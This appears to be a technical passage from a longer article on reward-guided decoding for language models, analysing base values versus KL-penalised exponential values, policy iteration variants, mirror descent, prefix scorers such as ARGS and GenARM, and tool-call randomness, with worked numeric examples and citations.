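Zhou and colleagues also use this tree to argue that base-value guidance can diverge further from the base policy than the optimum does. They give the limits of the two KL divergences as log(1/p_L) for base-value guidance and log(1/p_R) for the optimum, where p_L and p_R are the base probabilities of going left and right. But the limit for the optimum includes only the choice of branch. The optimum must also pick the winning move, which has base probability 0.05, and this adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, to its divergence over the whole response. Base-value guidance therefore has the larger limiting divergence only if p_L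 is less than one twentieth of p_R. If the two branches are equally likely under the base policy, its divergence approaches 0.69 nats and the optimum's approaches 3.69.

A second step reaches the optimum in the tree if its values include the KL penalty. At η = 0.1, the first step already plays the right branch as the optimum would. It wins there with probability 0.999 and diverges from the base model by 2.99 nats, which gives a net value of 0.999 − 0.299 = 0.70. This is the exponential value, so a second step that uses it chooses between the branches exactly as the optimum does. Without the penalty, the second evaluation would value the right branch at 0.999, and the new policy would go right slightly too often. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) proves more generally that a step based on values that include the KL penalty never lowers those values.

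The tree is an extreme case. In the three-token example from the first section, with one more token to decide success or failure and η = 0.5, the base policy scores 0.360 on the KL-regularized objective, the one-step policy 0.592 and the optimum 0.597, so one step delivers 98% of the available improvement. The base values of tokens A, B and C are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and their exponential values are 0.41, 0.72 and 0.95. Guiding the last token can turn many of the responses that begin with A into successes. The optimum accounts for this and gives A a probability of 0.41, while the one-step policy, which uses the base values, gives it 0.39. The one-step policy earns slightly more reward than the optimum, 0.818 against 0.806, because it diverges more from the base policy. The best possible reward at that divergence is 0.823.

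### Weak guidance

One step and the optimum achieve almost the same reward at η = 1 in the tree, and the same is true for any problem when guidance is weak. For small λ, the optimum multiplies each response's probability by about 1 + λ · [r(y) − V(s_0)], so its expected reward rises by about λ times the variance of reward under the base policy.

The guided policy has the same initial rate. By the performance difference lemma, its gain is the sum of its advantages along the response. For small λ, each advantage is about λ times the variance of the base value across possible next tokens. The changes in base value from one token to the next are uncorrelated under the base policy, so their variances add up to the variance of the final reward.

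The two policies separate only at higher orders. Their log-probabilities for a token differ because W and V differ, and for small λ the main difference is the variance term given earlier. Putting that term into the formula for the shortfall gives

J(π*) − J(π_λ) ≈ (λ³/8) · E_ref Σ_t Var_z[Var(r | s_t, z)]

Here Var(r | s_t, z) is the reward variance that remains after token z, and the outer variance measures how much it differs between next tokens. The available improvement is proportional to λ, so the fraction that one step loses is proportional to λ². Halving a small λ cuts this fraction to about a quarter. Weak guidance by base values loses least when every possible next token leaves the same reward variance, because this leading term is then zero, however much the tokens differ in average reward.

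Whether a given λ is weak depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 10, so λ = 2 can be weak for a reward between 0 and 1 and strong for a reward model whose scores run from −10 to 10.

### Rewards of 0 or 1

The tree misleads base-value guidance because it has three reward levels. If the reward is always 0 or 1, the exponential value depends only on the chance of success:

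W(s) = η log(1 + V(s) · (e^λ − 1))

This function increases with V(s), so both values rank the possible next tokens in the same order, but they differ in how strongly they favour the better ones. The optimum multiplies a token's base probability by 1 + V · (e^λ − 1), while base-value guidance multiplies it by e^(λV). If two tokens have success probabilities of 0.52 and 0.50 and λ = 50, the optimum favours the better token by a factor of 1.04, compared with 2.7 for base-value guidance.

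As λ grows, both policies' success probabilities approach 1 if the values are exact and the base policy has some chance of succeeding. The optimum approaches the base policy's distribution conditional on success, which FUDGE is designed to approximate. Its divergence from the base policy approaches log(1/V(s_0)), the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds, which is 1.02 nats in the three-token example. Base-value guidance approaches the greedy policy, which in this example always writes C and then the winning token, at a divergence of 2.41 nats.

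When the reward is a correctness check, strong guidance by exact base values loses almost no reward compared with the optimum. But it drifts further from the base model than it needs to, because it gives almost no probability to tokens that are only slightly worse than the best one. Learned reward models give many different scores, so guidance can also lose reward with them, as it does in the tree.

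### Block length is the number of decisions

The base value and the exponential value of a finished response both equal its reward, so one step is exactly optimal at the last decision. A problem with only one decision therefore has no shortfall. Choosing among whole responses is such a problem, because no further decisions follow the choice.

If the policy chooses a complete path at once, the tree becomes a single decision. The three paths have base probabilities 0.5, 0.025 and 0.475, and rewards 0.1, 1 and 0, respectively. Weighting each path's base probability by exp(r/η) and normalizing gives the optimum directly.

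Blocks of tokens are an intermediate option between single tokens and whole responses. In the theory of Zhou and colleagues, an action can be either a token or a block. A policy that writes a 500-token response in 50-token blocks makes 10 decisions. A combination of tokens within a block gets credit for its joint result, even if the base policy would rarely follow the first token with the right second one. But the base value still doesn't account for better choices in later blocks.

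Longer blocks are harder to sample because the number of possible blocks grows exponentially with their length, whereas a sampler can score every token in a vocabulary. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse rejection sampling, which draws candidates from the base policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. The number of draws grows with the largest density ratio between the optimum and the base policy. These ratios multiply along the response, so if each of H decisions has a ratio of at most 2, the ratio for the whole response can reach 2^H. Sampling one decision at a time with exact exponential values takes a number of draws roughly proportional to 2H.

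In the tree at η = 0.1, the winning path is about 40 times as likely under the optimal policy as under the base policy. For the two decisions taken separately, the largest such ratios are about 2 and 20. With only two decisions, this makes little difference to the amount of sampling needed, but with hundreds, sampling whole responses can become infeasible.

The blockwise method of Mudgal and colleagues only approximates the rule discussed here, because it keeps the best of K sampled blocks instead of sampling by exponential weight. When a block covers the whole response, the method becomes best-of-n. Mudgal and colleagues cite a result that best-of-n almost samples from the KL-penalised optimum, and they present the blockwise method as a bridge between best-of-n and token-level guidance. A system using blocks of M tokens can also show text after the first block, while best-of-n has to finish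 every candidate first.

### Two objectives for the same method

The two papers disagree partly about which problem guided decoding should solve. Mudgal and colleagues solve the one-token problem from the first section, in which the base policy takes over after the next token. They acknowledge that this problem is "more restrictive" than an objective over whole responses, and they don't claim that their blockwise method solves the whole-response problem either.

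Mudgal and colleagues nevertheless plot reward against whole-response divergence in their experiments. They note that this favours the competing training methods PPO, DPO and IPO, which optimize that trade-off directly. Zhou and colleagues adopt the whole-response objective from the start and call the base value the wrong function for guidance.

The whole-response score is the better measure of what one step delivers, because the guided policy generates every token the user receives. By that measure, Zhou and colleagues are right that base-value guidance is generally suboptimal, and the tree example shows that the shortfall can be large. But it is still a valid policy improvement step and is guaranteed not to lower reward.

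### The price of exponential values

The same completions can give either average, but the base value is easier to estimate when η is small, because a few high rewards then dominate the average of exp(r/η). In the right branch of the tree at η = 0.1, the 5% of completions that succeed account for 99.9% of that average, so an estimate from a small sample depends almost entirely on whether the sample contains one of them.

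With eight completions from this branch, there is a 66% chance that all of them fail. If they do, the estimated exponential value is 0, while the true value is 0.70. Averaged over samples of eight, the estimate is 0.27. At η = 0.5, the relative error is much smaller, with a true value of 0.14 and an average estimate of 0.11. The exponential estimate is biased because it takes the logarithm of a noisy average, whereas the plain average reward is unbiased in both cases.

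Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) use an estimate of this kind in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* to retrain models on mathematics problems. They draw eight base-model responses per prompt, estimate the exponential value of the prompt and then train the model towards the optimum. They prove that the estimate's bias shrinks quickly with more samples if the base model's chance of success is bounded away from zero. They set η to 0.5 for the value estimate, to make it smoother, and to 0.001 for training, so the two correspond to very different KL divergences from the base model. Guided decoding would need such estimates at every prefix, not just at the prompt.

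Q♯, a method from Zhou and colleagues, trains a network to predict the whole distribution of rewards that the base policy would earn from a prefix. It computes the exponential value from that distribution instead of averaging exponentials directly, so one network works for many values of η. For training data, the current guided policy writes the beginning of a response and the base policy finishes it, so the network learns about prefixes that guidance reaches. The training target stays fixed as the guided policy changes, because the exponential value is always defined by the base policy's completions.

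Their error bound shows when this is feasible. For general rewards, it contains a term that can grow exponentially with 1/η where the exponential value is far below the maximum reward. For rewards of 0 or 1, the bound instead contains 1/p, where p is the base policy's chance of success from a prefix. Rare successes are therefore still hard to learn about, but lowering η does not make this exponentially harder.

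Even for these simple rewards, exponential values require a more precise scorer than base values do. If λ = 10 and a network predicts a success probability of 0.002 when the truth is 0.001, the error changes the base-value weight by 1% but nearly doubles the weight in the optimal rule. Estimates of exponential values therefore need small relative errors where successes are rarest. Rohatgi and colleagues call the exact calculation typically intractable, so practical systems have to learn an approximation.

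## What does repeating the step add when the values are exact?

A second step measures the guided policy's values and uses them to choose again. Papers call several such procedures iteration, but they do not all lead to the same policy, even when the values are exact. They differ in whether they subtract a KL penalty from the reward and in whether each round reweights the base policy or the latest guided policy.

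| Procedure | What each round evaluates | What it reweights | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy iteration | Reward | Nothing; it takes the best token | Highest reward |
| Soft policy iteration | Reward minus KL cost | Base policy | KL-penalised optimum |
| Moving reference | Reward, plain or exponentiated | Latest guided policy | Highest reward, approached gradually |
| Fixed reference, reward only | Reward | Base policy | In general, neither optimum |

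### Greedy policy iteration

Let V_k(s, z) be the average reward when the policy π_k completes the prefix s with token z appended. Greedy policy iteration starts from the base policy π_0 and repeats

π_{k+1}(s) = the token z with the highest V_k(s, z)

The improvement theorem holds for any starting policy, so it applies to each π_k in turn, and no round lowers the expected reward.

If responses have at most T tokens, the procedure reaches an optimal policy within T rounds. A complete response has the same reward whichever policy wrote it, so π_1 already makes the last decision optimally. If π_k makes the last k decisions optimally, then V_k gives the optimal value of every token at the decision before those, so π_{k+1} makes that decision optimally too. Li and Bertsekas cite the classical form of this result, that policy iteration reaches an optimal policy after finitely many rounds.

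T rounds are needed only in the worst case. In the three-state example, one rollout step gains nothing over 100 moves, but a second step finds the best sequence. The first step changes the policy at state 2 so that it moves on to state 3, but a sequence that starts in state 1 and stays there never reaches state 2. The second step evaluates a move to state 2 with this better continuation and therefore chooses it. A second step can therefore help even when the first produces no measurable gain.

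When the reward is 0 or 1, one greedy step already succeeds on every prompt that the base policy has any chance of solving, so repeating the step cannot raise the reward.

Each further round takes much more computation if the program runs it during use. To evaluate a candidate, double rollout completes the text with the rollout policy, which runs its own simulations at every word. According to Li and Bertsekas, the computation grows by a factor of order qN per round, for q candidates and N words. If one completion per candidate is enough, k rounds generate about q^k · N^(k+1) / (k+1)! words. With 10 candidates and 200 words, that is 200,000 words for one round, 133 million for two and 67 billion for three. Training a new scorer on the guided policy's responses avoids this multiplication, because each round then adds one training run.

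### Soft policy iteration

Soft policy iteration keeps the base policy as a fixed reference and includes the KL cost in the values. Let J_k(s) be the score that π_k earns from prefix s onwards, which is its expected reward minus η times the KL divergence of the tokens still to come. The update is

π_{k+1}(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · exp(J_k(s, z)/η)

J_0 is the base value, so π_1 is exactly the guided decoding rule.

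Repeating the step reaches the KL-penalised optimum, again within T rounds. π_1 is optimal at the last decision, so J_1 equals the exponential value wherever one decision remains. π_2 is therefore optimal at the last two decisions, and so on, which is why two rounds are enough in the two-decision tree of Zhou and colleagues.

There is also an exact formula for what each round gains. At a single prefix, switching from π_k to π_{k+1} while π_k still writes the rest raises the score by η · KL(π_k‖π_{k+1}). Adding these gains along the new policy's responses gives

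J(π_{k+1}) − J(π_k) = η · E_{π_{k+1}} Σ_t KL(π_k‖π_{k+1})

with each divergence taken at s_t. In the three-token example with η = 0.5, the second round moves the first token's probabilities by only 0.009 nats, so it adds 0.005 to the score. All later rounds together can add no more than the first step's shortfall, which the previous section measured.

Much of the literature treats problems that never end and in which later rewards are discounted. These problems have no last decision to start from, so the proofs use a contraction, meaning each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the error by a constant factor. *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates* (2026) uses a contraction to show that every policy has a unique set of regularised values. *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers KL penalties towards a fixed reference and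 proves linear convergence, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per round.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) uses a version for conversations in which each round moves only part of the way. The central inequality in its proof multiplies the KL divergence from the target policy by 1 minus the product of the step size and the weight on the KL penalty. If that product is 1, the update becomes a full round of soft policy iteration.

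### Making the guided policy the new reference

A designer can instead treat the guided policy as the new base policy and guide it again. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes this as a change of objective. When the reference is fixed, the target of training is the KL-penalised optimum near the original model. If the reference is updated every round, the penalty limits only how far the policy moves in each round, and the procedure as a whole maximises the reward without a penalty.

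With exponential values, the first round multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(λr(y)) and normalizes. The second round does the same to the result, so the total factor is exp(2λr(y)). Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) state in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that k exact rounds at strength λ give the same policy as one round at strength kλ. That policy is already the best one at its divergence from the base model. Repeating the step therefore only moves the policy further from the base model, which raising λ in a single round would also do.

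*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) mixes the two kinds of reference. Its target for the next policy is proportional to

π_0(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α) · exp(A(y)/β)

where π_0 is the original model, π_t the latest policy and A the advantage of a whole response. If A differs from the reward only by a constant for each prompt, every round turns the current total strength c into (1 − α)c + 1/β. This settles at 1/(αβ). With α = 0.1, the rounds converge to the KL-penalised optimum at ten times the strength of a single round. Only at α = 0 does the strength grow without limit.

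Repetition can still make good responses easier to find by sampling. Shu and colleagues prove that drawing samples from successively improved policies is more likely to produce a good response than drawing the same number from the base policy. Suppose the base policy solves a problem 1% of the time and each round multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7. A hundred draws from the base policy include a success with probability 63%, while five rounds of 20 draws do so with probability above 99.99%. But this calculation assumes each round reaches its exact target. The first 20 draws all fail with probability 82%, in which case a program that uses only those draws has no success to learn from.

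#### Plain values and mirror descent

The closed form does not hold for plain average rewards. The update is then

π_{k+1}(z | s) ∝ π_k(z | s) · exp(λ · V_k(s, z))

This is mirror descent, an optimization method. Each round chooses the policy that maximizes λ times the current value estimate minus the KL divergence from the current policy. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) derives several reinforcement learning algorithms from updates of this form.

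This update is also the natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures the length of a step by the change in the policy's probabilities instead of the change in its parameters. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) explains that the two updates are the same when the policy has a separate adjustable number for each token at each prefix. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls this update "soft policy iteration", although in that paper the reference moves and the values include no KL penalty.

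Writing out the rounds shows what the repetition does:

π_k(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · exp(λ · [V_0(s, z) + … + V_{k−1}(s, z)])

The policy thus depends on the average of the values from all rounds so far. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues, 2020) identifies this averaging as an implicit effect of KL regularization. The averaging makes guided decoding with a frozen model harder in practice, because the system must keep every earlier scorer or train one network to predict their sum.

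For text, the average is closely related to the exponential value. Let π_b be the KL-penalised optimum at strength b, and let V_b(s) be the average reward when π_b completes the prefix s. Differentiating λW(s) with respect to λ gives V_λ(s), and therefore

W(s) = (1/λ) ∫₀^λ V_b(s) db

The exponential value is the average of the ordinary values of all the policies on the path from the base policy to the optimum. Mirror descent in very many, very weak rounds adds up these same values, so it follows the KL-penalised optima as its total strength grows. One full-strength step instead uses the base policy's value for the whole path.

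In the three-token example, replacing one round at λ = 2 with two at λ = 1 reduces the shortfall from 0.0047 to 0.0012. Two rounds at λ = 2 give a reward of 0.974 at a divergence of 0.92 nats from the base model. A single round at λ = 3.4 reaches the same divergence but gives a reward of 0.960, while the best possible reward at that divergence is 0.982. With plain values, repeating the step can therefore give a better trade-off between reward and divergence than increasing λ, but it cannot do better than the KL-penalised optima.

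#### How fast mirror descent reaches the highest reward

Lee and Ryu (2025), in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, prove a convergence rate that suits language models, because it needs no discounting and allows any starting policy that gives every token a positive probability. For responses of at most T tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, their bound implies

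highest reward − reward of π_k ≤ (D/λ + T) / (k + 1)

where D is the KL divergence of a best policy from the base policy over whole responses. Barua and Khodadadian give a similar bound for a policy that starts by choosing all actions with equal probability, which a language model does not.

The proof applies the performance difference lemma along the best policy's path. At each prefix on that path, a round either brings the policy closer to the best one or raises the value of the prefix. The total divergence to remove is D, and the values at the T prefixes can together rise by at most T. No round lowers the reward, so the latest policy is at least as good as the average over all rounds.

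This guarantee is weak for long responses. If the base policy solves a problem 1% of the time, one optimal policy has D = log 100 = 4.6. At λ = 2 and T = 500, the numerator is about 502, so the bound falls below 1 only after more than 500 rounds, by which time greedy policy iteration has finished.

The rate 1/k is the best possible at a fixed strength λ. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026) proves a matching lower bound on problems with random transitions, but the same limit applies to text, even for a single choice between two tokens. If the tokens are equally likely at first and their rewards differ by d, the expected loss after k rounds is d / (1 + exp(λkd)). For any k, a difference of d = 1.28/(λk) leaves a loss of 0.28/(λk), so no rate faster than 1/k can hold for all reward differences.

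Raising the strength each round gives geometric convergence. In the best case of Barua and Khodadadian's finite-horizon theorem, each round multiplies the bound by 1 − 1/T, so halving it takes about 350 rounds when T = 500.

Updating the decisions from last to first is much faster than updating them all at once. The sample-complexity paper does this, evaluating each decision with the already updated policy for later decisions. One sweep with a sufficiently strong update then reaches any accuracy chosen in advance. But the sweep has to cover every state, and a language model has far too many prefixes for that.

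### Leaving the KL cost out of the values

Some methods keep the base policy as the reference but evaluate the guided policy by reward alone:

π_{k+1}(z | s) ∝ π_ref(z | s) · exp(λ · V_k(s, z))

The first round is the usual guided decoding rule. By the same backward argument, the policy stops changing within T rounds. Each prefix s then has the value U(s), the average reward that the final policy earns from s. With one decision left, U exceeds the exponential value by η times the final policy's KL divergence from the base model at that decision. The final policy therefore overvalues prefixes from which success requires a large departure from the base model.

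Consider a base policy that goes left or right with equal probability. Left always gives a reward of 0.5. Right gives 1 if the next token is one that the base policy writes 3 times in 10,000, and 0 otherwise. Set η = 0.1.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL divergence | Reward minus η · KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One step | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.433 |
| KL-penalised optimum | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.436 |
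| End point with reward-only values | 0.86 | 7.07 | 0.15 |

After one step, the guided policy picks the winning token on the right with probability 0.87. A second evaluation by reward alone therefore ranks right far above left, but it ignores the winning token's penalty of 6.7 nats. The step would look like a large success judged by reward alone, even though the penalised score ends up below the unguided model's.

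Repeating the step can also lower the reward itself. In the three-token example at λ = 2, the second round lowers it from 0.818 to 0.788. Guiding the last token brings the values of A, B and C closer together, so the same λ favours C less strongly. The improvement theorem does not rule this out, because each round reweights the base policy instead of improving on the guided policy it has just evaluated. The end point still earns at least as much reward as the base policy.

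In *Iterative Value Function Optimization for Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to find the KL-penalised optimum, but their optimal value leaves out the KL cost, so reweighting the base policy with it leads to the end point U instead. Their pseudocode also replaces the base policy with the guided policy after each round, which would be mirror descent.

### When a second step changes anything

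A second evaluation matters only if a response contains at least two decisions. With only one, another round can only increase the strength. Longer blocks mean fewer decisions per response, so they leave less for repetition to correct.

The guidance must also be strong for repeating the step to help much. Soft policy iteration can recover only the fraction of the available improvement that one step misses, and that fraction shrinks with λ² when guidance is weak.

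Finally, repeating the step adds something only if better later choices raise the value of some next tokens more than others. An equal increase for every token cancels when the rule normalizes the probabilities. Under weak guidance, better later choices help most after tokens whose completions under the base policy vary most in reward, so a second step shifts probability towards those tokens.

The ranking of two tokens can even reverse, as it does in the tree once guidance improves the second decision. Greedy policy iteration responds only to such a reversal, while soft policy iteration also responds to smaller changes in the gaps between values.

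### Values borrowed from a better policy

The second round needs the values of an improved policy. If a developer already has a model fine-tuned for the same reward, that model can replace the policy from a first round of guided decoding. Completing prefixes with this helper model takes about as much compute as completing them with the base model, so the developer avoids the nested simulations of double rollout. The compute-intensive improvement happened earlier, during the helper's training. Transfer Q*, a guided decoding method from 2024, uses an already aligned model in this way. *Rewarding Progress* similarly scores each step of a solution by how much it raises a separate "prover" policy's chance of success.

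In the greedy limit, the improvement theorem applies with the helper as the starting policy, so the resulting policy earns at least as much as the helper. This guarantee fails at a finite λ. Suppose going right always gives a reward of 0.5, and going left gives 1 only if the policy then writes a token that the base policy writes once in a million times. The helper always writes that token, so its value for left is 1. With equal base probabilities for left and right and λ = 5, the guided policy goes left 92% of the time and then almost never writes the winning token. Its average reward is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the base policy.

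Penalising the helper's values for its KL divergence from the base policy corrects this. At η = 0.2, the penalty for the winning token is 2.8, so left is worth −1.8 and the guided policy avoids it. The gain formula for soft policy iteration holds for any starting policy with a finite divergence from the base model, so one step from the helper's penalised values scores at least as well as the helper. If the helper is the KL-penalised optimum at the same η, its penalised values are the exponential values, and one step reproduces the optimum.

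A stronger helper does not always give more useful values. If a helper can solve a problem from any prefix and the values count only reward, every token has a value of 1, so the values give the base model no guidance. Penalised values still differ between these tokens, because some of the helper's solutions are much less likely under the base model than others.

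## Which conditions of the theory does text generation meet?

When a language model answers a single prompt, transitions are deterministic, the response has a maximum length, and the base policy can resume from any prefix, as the theory assumes. The sampler also observes the full state, because the prefix contains everything that the reward and the base policy's later choices depend on.

A text sampler can start each simulation from the actual state, which is not possible in most decision problems. *Reinforcement Learning for POMDP* (Bhattacharya, Badyal and colleagues, 2020) applies rollout to a simulated robot that repairs a pipeline without knowing which sections have ruptured. The robot has to work with probabilities over as many as 10^26 possible states, and each simulation begins by drawing one of them at random.

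The base policy includes the sampling settings as well as the model's weights. If an application normally samples from only the ten most probable tokens, the completions used to estimate the base values should be sampled the same way. Otherwise the values belong to a different policy, and the guarantee compares the guided text with that policy's text rather than the application's normal output.

### Choosing among a few candidates

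The GPT model that Li and Bertsekas use in their experiments has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A scorer that reads one extended prefix at a time would need about 50,000 calls to choose a single token, so practical systems score only a short list of candidates. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) tested *ARGS*, an early guided decoding method, and found only slight differences between using 10 and 40 candidates.

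The improvement theorem survives if the candidates are random draws from the base policy, as in the blockwise variant of controlled decoding. Let z_1, …, z_K be K such draws, and let the sampler keep the one with the highest base value. Then

E[max_i V(s, z_i)] ≥ E[V(s, z_1)] = V(s)

because the maximum is never below the first draw. The advantage is therefore nonnegative at every prefix, which is all that the performance difference lemma requires. The argument also covers samplers that choose among the K draws with probabilities proportional to exp(λV).

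In the three-token example, four draws per choice give A, B and C the probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, and raise the mean value of the choice from 0.36 to 0.60. Token C is missing from 66% of the sets of four, so a small K limits the gain. A small K also limits the drift, because a candidate's probability at each choice can be at most K times its probability under the base policy.

Keeping the k most probable tokens is riskier. Bertsekas uses the term "simplified rollout" for rollout with a reduced list of candidates. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (Li, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) shows that simplified rollout keeps its guarantee if the base policy's own choice is always on the list. This condition holds for any k when the base policy always writes the most probable token. But a policy that samples has no single choice to keep on the list, and its rarer tokens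 may account for much of its expected reward.

A greedy step restricted to the most probable tokens can do worse than the unguided model, even when its values are exact. For example, suppose that three tokens have base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and base values of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.9. The unguided model averages 0.285, but a greedy step restricted to the two most probable tokens gets 0.25. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the omitted tokens have a total probability of δ, the loss relative to the unguided model is at most δ per token. Over 500 tokens with δ = 0.001, this bound allows a total loss of 0.5.

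Developers can restore the guarantee in two ways. They can treat top-k sampling as part of the base policy and compute the values from completions sampled with the same limit. Or they can add one random draw from the full base policy to the candidate list and always take the highest-valued candidate, which is then worth at least V(s) on average.

### Scores for unfinished responses

The guarantee also requires the right kind of score. ARGS appends each candidate token to the prefix and scores the unfinished text with a reward model trained on complete responses. It adds this reward, multiplied by a weight w, to the base model's score for the token. It then picks the candidate with the highest total or samples one in proportion to the exponentiated totals. Khanov and colleagues found that average reward rises with w up to a point and then falls. They suggest that a high w may favour short-term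 rewards.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained on pairs of complete responses may give unfinished text any score. The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two complete responses, so it doesn't constrain the scores of unfinished text. In their extreme example, the model scores every unfinished response at zero and every finished one correctly, so guidance has no effect until the last token.

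A real network generalizes from the complete responses it has seen, so its scores for prefixes will not be arbitrary. But it may rate a prefix as if the response ended there. For an arithmetic problem, "The answer is 40" could then score higher than "First, add the tens", even if the base policy reaches the right answer more often from the second. *TreeBoN* (2024) cut responses to a third of their length and found little correlation between the reward for the partial text and the reward for the full response, even when the cut came at the end of a semantically complete segment.

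Hu and colleagues compared several kinds of prefix score for guiding Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, at every token. They tested them on 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions, and used a separate reward model to grade the finished responses.

| Score for a prefix | Harmful requests | General instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −6.47 | 1.81 |
| Reward model on unfinished text (ARGS) | −3.51 | −9.57 |
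| Reward model after a simulated continuation (Transfer Q*) | −4.52 | −2.94 |
| Scorer fitted to the final reward at every prefix | 12.99 | 3.13 |
| Scorer whose average over the response fits the reward | 16.25 | 5.53 |

ARGS improved responses to harmful requests but made responses to general instructions much worse. Exact base values would have prevented that loss. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prefix score, because the trained scorers learned from a larger reward model than the one used by ARGS and Transfer Q*. All the methods also used the same guidance strength, which may have been too high for some of them.

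#### Repairs

Controlled decoding trains its scorer to predict the base value, which is the quantity the theorem requires. Other repairs use different targets. Rashid and colleagues, for example, cut both responses in each training pair to the same length and give the prefixes the preference label of the full responses. With unlimited data, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that a response starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second. These odds average over endings in the preference data, which the base policy may rarely generate, and they measure the chance of winning a comparison instead of the average reward. The improvement theorem therefore doesn't cover them.

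*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a prefix by its best possible completion. A training constraint ties each prefix's score to the highest score among its one-token extensions. This score is the optimal value when there is no penalty for drifting from the base model. Under sampled guidance, it has the same weakness as values taken from a stronger helper model, because it is based on completions that the guided policy may almost never write.

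*GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward for a response as the sum of its tokens' log probabilities under a second language model, π_r. Training still compares only complete responses. At generation time, the sampler multiplies π_ref(z | s) by π_r(z | s)^(1/β), where β controls how strongly the reward affects sampling, and normalizes.

Xu and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Their proof concerns complete responses, so the scores for single tokens can still be wrong for guidance. If π_r fits the rewards perfectly, it scores a token by summing the exponentiated rewards of all possible endings with equal weight. The exponential value instead weights each ending by its probability under the base policy. GenARM therefore need not reach the KL-penalised optimum, and the improvement theorem gives it no guarantee.

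GenARM still clearly beat ARGS on 300 prompts, with GPT-4 judging its response better 65% of the time and worse 26% of the time. In a further test, Xu and colleagues found that ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses grew longer.

The scorer in the last row of the earlier table has a similar theoretical gap. Hu and colleagues require only that its scores average to the reward over a response. A scorer that gave zero to every unfinished prefix and T times the reward at the end of a T-token response would meet this requirement, and that is almost the extreme example of Rashid and colleagues. In practice, the trained scorer gave lower scores to local damage. When Hu and colleagues inserted "Banana elephant purple." halfway through responses to ordinary prompts, it scored those tokens 4.8 standard deviations below the rest, compared with only 1.3 for the scorer fitted to the final reward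 at every prefix. The better results in the table thus depend on how the network generalizes, which the theory does not describe.

### Stopping the simulations early

A program can also simulate a few tokens after each candidate and then score the unfinished text. This method is called truncated rollout, and the score serves as the terminal value. Li and Bertsekas note that truncated rollout does not always beat the base policy, although they call the known failures artificial and apparently rare.

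The paper's own task suits truncation well because its reward, the log-probability of a text, accumulates word by word, so a simulation of 10 words already contains part of it. A reward model for finished responses gives no reward before the end, so the result of a short simulation depends entirely on the terminal value.

For approximate improvement, Bhattacharya and colleagues require the terminal value to be close to the base value. In text generation without discounting, if the terminal value is within ε of the base value at every prefix, the loss is at most 2ε per token. If the two values are equal, the guarantee holds in full for simulations of any length.

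Li, Johansson and colleagues use a weaker requirement, the sequential improvement condition. For text, it holds if a finished response gets its actual reward and one more token from the base policy never lowers the terminal value on average. A greedy policy with m simulated tokens then earns at least the average terminal value m + 1 tokens ahead. This guarantee can be weak because it depends on the terminal value. For example, if rewards can't be negative, scoring all unfinished text at zero meets the condition but guarantees only a reward of at least zero.

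Transfer Q* met neither condition in Xu and colleagues' tests. To save time, they simulated only 20 tokens after each of 10 candidates and scored the partial text with a reward model meant for complete responses. Transfer Q* lost to GenARM on 66% of prompts and won on 28%.

### When someone else writes part of the text

Transitions are random when an agent searches the web or talks to a user, because the agent does not control the text that a tool, web page or person adds after its message.

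The base-value step keeps its guarantee because the performance difference lemma still holds when V(s, z) averages over these replies as well as over the base policy's later tokens. The guarantee of Bhattacharya and colleagues also allows random transitions. However, the step's guarantee now covers only the average reward, so the greedy policy can earn less than the base value on an unlucky run. The minimum gain for rewards of 0 or 1 also no longer holds.

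The exponential value fares worse. Suppose that an agent can answer from memory for a certain reward of 0.6, or call a tool that leads to a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Memory is the better choice. At η = 0.1, the exponential value of the tool is

0.1 · log(0.5 · e^10 + 0.5 · e^0) ≈ 0.93

although its average reward is 0.5. If the base policy chooses each option half the time, the results are as follows.

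| Policy | Chance of calling the tool | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| Guided by base values | 0.27 | 0.573 |
| Guided by exponential values | 0.96 | 0.504 |

Guidance by exponential values does worse than no guidance. The formula treats the tool's success as something the policy can bring about with a KL penalty of log 2 nats, or 0.07 in reward, but that success is actually due to chance. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* attributes it to the implicit assumption that the agent can influence the environment's responses.

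The remedy is to let the policy change only its own choices. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) does this by fixing the transition probabilities at their true values and optimizing only the probabilities of actions. For an agent, this gives two rules:

- At the agent's own tokens, W(s) = η log Σ_z π_ref(z | s) · exp(W(s, z)/η).
- At a reply o from outside, W(s) = Σ_o P(o | s) · W(s, o).

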